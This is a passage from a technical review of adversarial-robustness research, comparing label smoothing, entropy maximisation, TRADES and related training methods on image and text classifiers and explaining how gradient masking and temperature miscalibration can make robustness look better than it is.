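Under 10-step PGD, label smoothing looks almost as robust as adversarial training and has nearly nine points more clean accuracy. Under 40-step PGD, both label smoothing and entropy maximisation do worse than guessing, while the adversarially trained network has lost only six points.

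The 10-step attack was weak because each step was a tenth of ε, so a pixel could move from its original value to the limit only if all ten steps went in the same direction. The attack still defeated the ordinary network, but not the other three.

The entropy network seems to keep some robustness at ε = 4/255, and Jin and colleagues conclude that entropy maximisation and label smoothing help only against small perturbations. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the network's accuracy was still falling quickly as PGD ran longer, from 58.5 percent at 10 steps to 36.7 percent at 20 and 21.1 percent at 40. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under 40-step PGD at the same ε was only about 1 percent.

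These results don't directly refute Shafahi and colleagues, who relied on added noise. Jin and colleagues list only random cropping and flipping as data augmentation.

### Signs of gradient masking

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a standard checklist for testing robustness. Researchers should adapt their attacks to the defence, use several kinds of attack, and check that each attack has converged. If accuracy keeps falling as PGD takes more steps, the attack hasn't converged.

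The results for transferred images in the table show another problem, which is that the entropy network's gradients were misleading the PGD attack. Transferred images are made on a substitute network, without the target's gradients. An attack that uses those gradients should be more successful, as it is against the adversarially trained network. But the entropy network kept 37.5 percent accuracy under 10-step PGD and only 13.3 percent on transferred images.

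Random search gives more direct evidence. Jin and colleagues took 1,000 test images and attacked them with PGD. Wherever PGD failed, they tried 10,000 random perturbations:

| Training | Images on which PGD failed | Of these, random search succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy maximisation | 368 | 20 |
| Label smoothing | 487 | 70 |
| Adversarial training | 493 | 0 |

Random perturbations rarely fool even an undefended network, so it is a bad sign when they succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. Random search found only a small part of what PGD missed, since the longer attacks defeated most of the remaining images.

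Jin and colleagues plotted the loss around eight test images for the entropy network. Two of the images each sat in a small "hole" in the loss, where an attack that follows the gradient can get stuck. This fits the high non-linearity they measured in the same kind of network. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) similarly found that larger steps, restarts and different starting points all help attacks succeed against label-smoothed networks, and called the apparent robustness "incomplete".

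Higher confidence can also seem to help. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), which is mainly about privacy, also tested negative label smoothing, which sets the target for the true class above 1. With γ = −0.1 and ten classes, the targets are 1.09 for the true class and −0.01 for the others. Ordinary label smoothing made a one-step attack less successful on almost all the networks, and negative smoothing could reduce its success even more. If opposite changes in confidence both appear to help, uncertainty is probably not the cause, and a weakened attack could explain both results.

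### How temperature can create an illusion of robustness

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) deliberately created false robustness. They trained a language model to label film reviews as positive or negative, then divided its logits by a very small or very large temperature. This changes the model's confidence but none of its predictions, so every adversarial example that works on the original model also works on the rescaled ones.

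The attacks on the models used TextFooler, which replaces words in a review, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters. Both programs make small changes and check how the model's confidence responds. All versions of the model had 89.0 percent accuracy on unaltered reviews.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 17.8% | 20.1% |
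| Overconfident | 99.98% | 54.4% | 65.6% |
| Overconfident, attacker corrects the temperature | | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Underconfident | 50.00007% | 21.0% | 32.2% |
| Underconfident, attacker corrects the temperature | | 17.8% | 22.0% |

The attacker needs the model's logits to correct the temperature but doesn't have to change the model. The attacker rescales the logits, uses the rescaled outputs to search for successful changes to the text, and submits the altered text to the original model. In the table, the attacker chooses the temperature that makes a test attack most successful. Fitting the temperature to clean examples, as one would for calibration, worked about as well on the overconfident model but did little against the underconfident one.

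Raina and colleagues explain that extreme confidence leaves almost no variation in the model's confidence to guide the attack. Rounding probably accounts for much of this. With two classes, temperature can't change which replacement word lowers the confidence most, so an attack that only compared confidences would be unaffected if computers stored them exactly. But when nearly every confidence rounds to 1, the attack can't rank the replacements.

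This can also happen by accident. One published form of adversarial training normalises the gradients, which made the model 99.97 percent confident on average. The model's accuracy under TextFooler was 56.5 percent, but correcting the temperature lowered it to 18.9 percent, about one point above the original model's.

Some of the robustness gained by changing the temperature can be real if the change is made during training. Raina and colleagues trained a model at a temperature of 200, which softens its outputs during training and so pushes its logits further apart. Even after they corrected the temperature for the attack, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8 to 26.8 percent, while clean accuracy fell by one point. This eight-point gain is much smaller than the 37 points that rescaling the finished model seemed to add.

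Correcting the temperature would probably not expose the weakness of the image networks that Jin and colleagues trained. The entropy network has an average logit margin of only 1.3, which is too small for rounding to matter. Its logits are nearly flat around the image, and dividing them by a constant doesn't change that. Testing a method that alters confidence therefore requires longer and more varied attacks as well as different temperatures.

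### Adding entropy to adversarial training

Jin and colleagues added entropy maximisation and label smoothing to adversarial training and tested the networks with cross-entropy PGD and a margin attack, which runs PGD on the gap between the true class's logit and its strongest rival's. These are the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | 40-step PGD | 40-step margin attack |
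|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.5% | 48.9% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 88.3% | 53.2% | 44.8% | 43.8% |
| Adversarial with entropy | 87.9% | 53.9% | 46.0% | 44.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 51.4% | 46.7% | 45.8% |

The gain in robust accuracy from entropy regularisation shrinks from 5.0 points under 10-step PGD to 2.9 under 40-step PGD and 0.9 under the margin attack. The gain from label smoothing shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.8 and then 0.1. The gain in clean accuracy, between one and two points, doesn't depend on the attack.

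Jin and colleagues also designed an attack for the entropy network. The attack runs PGD on cross-entropy with a smoothed label, using whichever amount of smoothing works best. The network had 45.05 percent accuracy under this attack, compared with 45.21 percent for TRADES. But the margin attack had already reduced the entropy network's accuracy to 44.5 percent, so the adapted attack was not the strongest available.

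The combined method passes several tests that entropy maximisation alone fails. Random search found no perturbations that PGD had missed, accuracy under PGD levelled off by about 200 steps, and large enough perturbations reduced it to zero. There is no sign of severe gradient masking, although the size of the gain still depends on the attack.

The evidence for a gain is better at larger perturbations. At ε = 16/255, twice the size used in training, entropy regularisation raised accuracy under the margin attack from 10.7 to 17.8 percent. Under the adapted attack, the gain over ordinary adversarial training was also about seven points.

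The comparison may favour entropy regularisation because Jin and colleagues trained every network for 120 epochs without early stopping. Robust accuracy usually falls late in adversarial training, so a method that reduces overfitting has an advantage that early stopping would partly remove.

Jin and colleagues also trained wide residual networks with an entropy weight of 1. On CIFAR-10, entropy raised accuracy from 45.5 to 53.0 percent under 40-step PGD and from 46.2 to 50.4 percent under the margin attack. This is the largest gain they found at ε = 8/255. Cross-entropy PGD was the stronger attack on the network trained without entropy, but the margin attack was stronger on the network trained with it. Cross-entropy PGD therefore overstates the robustness of the network trained with entropy, and AutoAttack, which they didn't use, might reduce the gain further.

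Results on other datasets varied. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, entropy regularisation raised clean accuracy from 59.7 to 62.5 percent and accuracy under the margin attack from 19.3 to 22.2 percent. On SVHN, it raised accuracy under 40-step PGD by two points but remained behind TRADES. On MNIST, with a small network, it lowered clean accuracy from 98.5 to 98.0 percent and raised accuracy under attack by about one point.

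### Label smoothing under stronger attacks

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) tested label smoothing in adversarial training with much longer attacks. They included 1,000-step PGD with ten restarts, and SPSA, which estimates the gradient by trying nearby images. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Smoothing | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on the margin | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
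| 0 | 52.31% | 50.55% | 61.69% |
| 0.2 | 52.92% | 50.90% | 61.93% |
| 0.4 | 52.96% | 50.44% | 61.53% |

Smoothing of 0.4 appears to give a gain of 0.65 points under cross-entropy PGD but a slight loss under the other two attacks. Smoothing of 0.2 gives a small gain under all three, but differences of a few tenths of a point could easily come from variation between training runs.

Lee and colleagues tested uniform smoothing on four datasets, using both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES on each. Under adaptive auto attack, smoothing raised robust accuracy in four of the eight comparisons and lowered it in the other four. Adding smoothing to TRADES raised clean accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.1 to 1.7 points, while robust accuracy changed by between -1.1 and +0.8 points.

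Their SVHN results show how misleading PGD can be:

| Adversarial training on SVHN | PGD | Adaptive auto attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 52.9% | 35.2% |
| Uniform smoothing | 66.2% | 38.4% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 76.5% | 42.0% |

Smoothing each label in proportion to its image's difficulty seems to add 24 points under PGD but adds only seven under the stronger attack. It still improved robust accuracy under the stronger attack in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 6.8 points. Uniform smoothing had the same average strength, so the way smoothing is distributed across images seems to matter more than the total amount.

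Uniform smoothing did somewhat better in Wu, Wang and Chen's experiment, adding 1.0 point under AutoAttack. Wei and colleagues noted in 2025 that many methods successfully use smoothed labels, often taken from a teacher network, but that researchers still lack a unified explanation of why these labels help.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

The best evidence for entropy maximisation comes from Wu and colleagues, who added it to TRADES and measured the results with AutoAttack. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven different weights on the TRADES penalty, three times each, and kept the epoch with the best robustness under PGD. These are the averages:

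| TRADES weight | Clean, plain | AutoAttack, plain | Clean, with entropy | AutoAttack, with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.6% | 46.9% | 87.1% | 44.2% |
| 6 | 81.5% | 48.0% | 85.6% | 46.6% |
| 9 | 79.4% | 48.5% | 84.7% | 47.8% |
| 12 | 77.9% | 48.2% | 83.5% | 48.7% |
| 15 | 76.6% | 48.4% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| 18 | 75.7% | 47.7% | 81.6% | 48.7% |
| 21 | 75.0% | 47.6% | 81.2% | 49.0% |

At a TRADES weight of 6, entropy raises clean accuracy by 4.2 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1.5 points. This may not be a simple trade-off, because softer outputs shrink the TRADES penalty, so the entropy version needs a larger weight to constrain the network as strongly.

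Comparing versions with nearly equal clean accuracy is a better test than comparing only the most robust version of each method, which can mislead because those versions may have very different clean accuracy. Plain TRADES with a weight of 3 and the entropy version with a weight of 12 both label about 83.5 percent of clean images correctly, but robust accuracy is 46.9 percent for plain TRADES and 48.7 percent for the entropy version. At about 81.3 percent clean accuracy, the entropy version's advantage is 1.0 percentage point.

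The most robust version without entropy regularisation has 48.5 percent robust accuracy and 79.4 percent clean accuracy. With a weight of 12, the entropy version is about equally robust, and its clean accuracy is four points higher. Entropy regularisation therefore improves the trade-off on this network and dataset, although it raises the highest robust accuracy by only half a point.

When Jin and colleagues added entropy to TRADES with the TRADES weight fixed at 3, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.0 to 85.8 percent and accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 46.7 to 46.4 percent. Lowering the weight in plain TRADES might produce some of the same change, so a test at a single weight can't establish that entropy eases the trade-off.

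Other changes to TRADES improve the trade-off by about as much, without rewarding entropy. Wu and colleagues report these results for the same type of network:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 3 | 83.6% | 46.9% |
| TRADES with entropy, weight 12 | 83.5% | 48.7% |
| TRADES with an intermediate attack step, weight 6 | 83.2% | 48.8% |
| TRADES with squared differences | 83.9% | 49.0% |
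| HAT, which reduces excessive margins | 85.0% | 48.6% |

Pang and colleagues' version of TRADES, which uses squared differences, does slightly better than the entropy version on both clean and robust accuracy, and HAT has 1.5 points more clean accuracy at about the same robustness. Adding a reward for uncertainty to the squared-difference version and retuning its weight raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.4, so the benefits of these methods don't simply add up.

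PGD also exaggerates the benefit in these experiments. The entropy version with a weight of 21 has the same clean accuracy as TRADES-AWP, 81.2 percent. It is 1.6 points more robust under 100-step PGD but only 0.4 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, its lead shrinks from 1.1 points under PGD to 0.1 under AutoAttack, though its clean accuracy is also 1.6 points higher. Wu and colleagues give no CIFAR-100 results for plain TRADES, so the effect of entropy alone on that dataset is unknown.

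The improvement on CIFAR-10 was much smaller for other network designs:

| Network | Clean, plain | AutoAttack, plain | Clean, with entropy | AutoAttack, with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet-18 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 81.9% | 49.7% |
| VGG-16 | 77.5% | 43.5% | 77.0% | 43.6% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.8% | 38.3% | 71.8% | 38.7% |

Wu and colleagues reused the weight that worked best for ResNet-18, so better tuning might help both the entropy version and plain TRADES. Without a full curve for each network, these results can't show whether the large improvement on ResNet-18 is typical.

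### Rewarding confidence instead

A method that rewards confidence has produced gains at least as large. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, measure how far the true class's probability stands apart from the others:

M = √( Σ_k (p_k − p_y)² / (K − 1) )

M looks like a standard deviation, except that it measures distances from p_y rather than the mean. It is 0 when all the classes are equally likely and 1 when the true class has all the probability. If the first class is the true one, M is 0.4 for the output (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and 0.7 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

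The method subtracts β · M from the loss, but only for attacked images that the network still labels correctly. If the network misclassifies an image, increasing M could lower the true class's probability even further.

Cross-entropy already rewards a high probability for the true class, so it isn't obvious what the new term adds. If the wrong classes are tied, M equals (K · p_y − 1)/(K − 1), and the combined loss pushes up the true class's logit with a strength of

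(1 − p_y) · ( 1 + β · p_y · K/(K − 1) )

The factor 1 − p_y comes from cross-entropy alone. With ten classes and β = 3, the value used in most of the experiments, the new term makes the push 2.7 times as strong at p_y = 0.5 and four times as strong at p_y = 0.9. It therefore gives more weight to images the network can already defend. This may be why it helps, since Lee and colleagues found that the hardest training images can reduce robustness.

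| Training | Clean, without M | AutoAttack, without M | Clean, with M | AutoAttack, with M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.2% | 51.9% | 86.1% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.7% | 53.1% | 85.4% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 56.6% | 24.1% | 58.0% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.0% | 24.7% | 60.7% | 26.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial | 48.8% | 17.9% | 49.7% | 20.0% |
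| Tiny ImageNet, TRADES | 49.1% | 16.8% | 51.8% | 19.7% |

The CIFAR-10 results are for a wide residual network, and the others are for a ResNet-18. Fakorede and colleagues also found gains of 1.2 and 2.8 points under AutoAttack on SVHN, though clean accuracy was slightly lower.

These gains don't seem to come from weakening the attack. In ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the new term added 0.5 points under 20-step PGD and 1.7 under AutoAttack, whereas entropy usually gains more under PGD. It also added 1.4 points under SPSA, which doesn't use the network's gradients.

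Fakorede and colleagues offer another, less convincing argument against gradient masking. They use M to guide PGD and find that the attack works almost as well as PGD on cross-entropy. But they attack networks trained without the new term, so the experiment can't show whether training with it distorts the gradients.

The experiments varied β but not the TRADES weight, so they do not give a full trade-off curve either. In ordinary adversarial training, however, β = 1 raised accuracy from 86.2 to 86.8 percent on clean images and from 51.9 to 53.2 percent under AutoAttack. Together with the gains from Nasty Adversarial Training, which makes outputs sparser, this is a reason to doubt that a better trade-off requires greater uncertainty.

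### Larger networks and synthetic images

There appear to be no tests from 2025 or 2026 of an entropy reward in adversarial training with synthetic images, or in networks larger than the ones above. This gap matters because synthetic images have improved robustness far more than entropy has. Huang and colleagues list a wide residual network, trained with a million synthetic images, that has 91.1 percent clean accuracy and 63.4 percent accuracy under AutoAttack before they add feature alignment. Wu and colleagues' most robust entropy network, a smaller SENet-18, has 81.9 percent clean accuracy and 49.7 percent under AutoAttack.

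Entropy regularisation may help less in such a setting. If it works partly by reducing overfitting, its effect overlaps with that of the synthetic images and weight averaging that Huang and colleagues use. Jin and colleagues found that the best entropy weight was lower for their wide residual networks than for ResNet-18, at 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

The closest available experiment is discouraging. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) added a large collection of unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 and used a classifier to label them. Smoothing these labels lowered robust accuracy, with no clear relation to the amount of smoothing, even though some labels were wrong and smoothing should have limited the damage. However, the experiment smoothed only the labels of the added photographs and didn't test an entropy reward.
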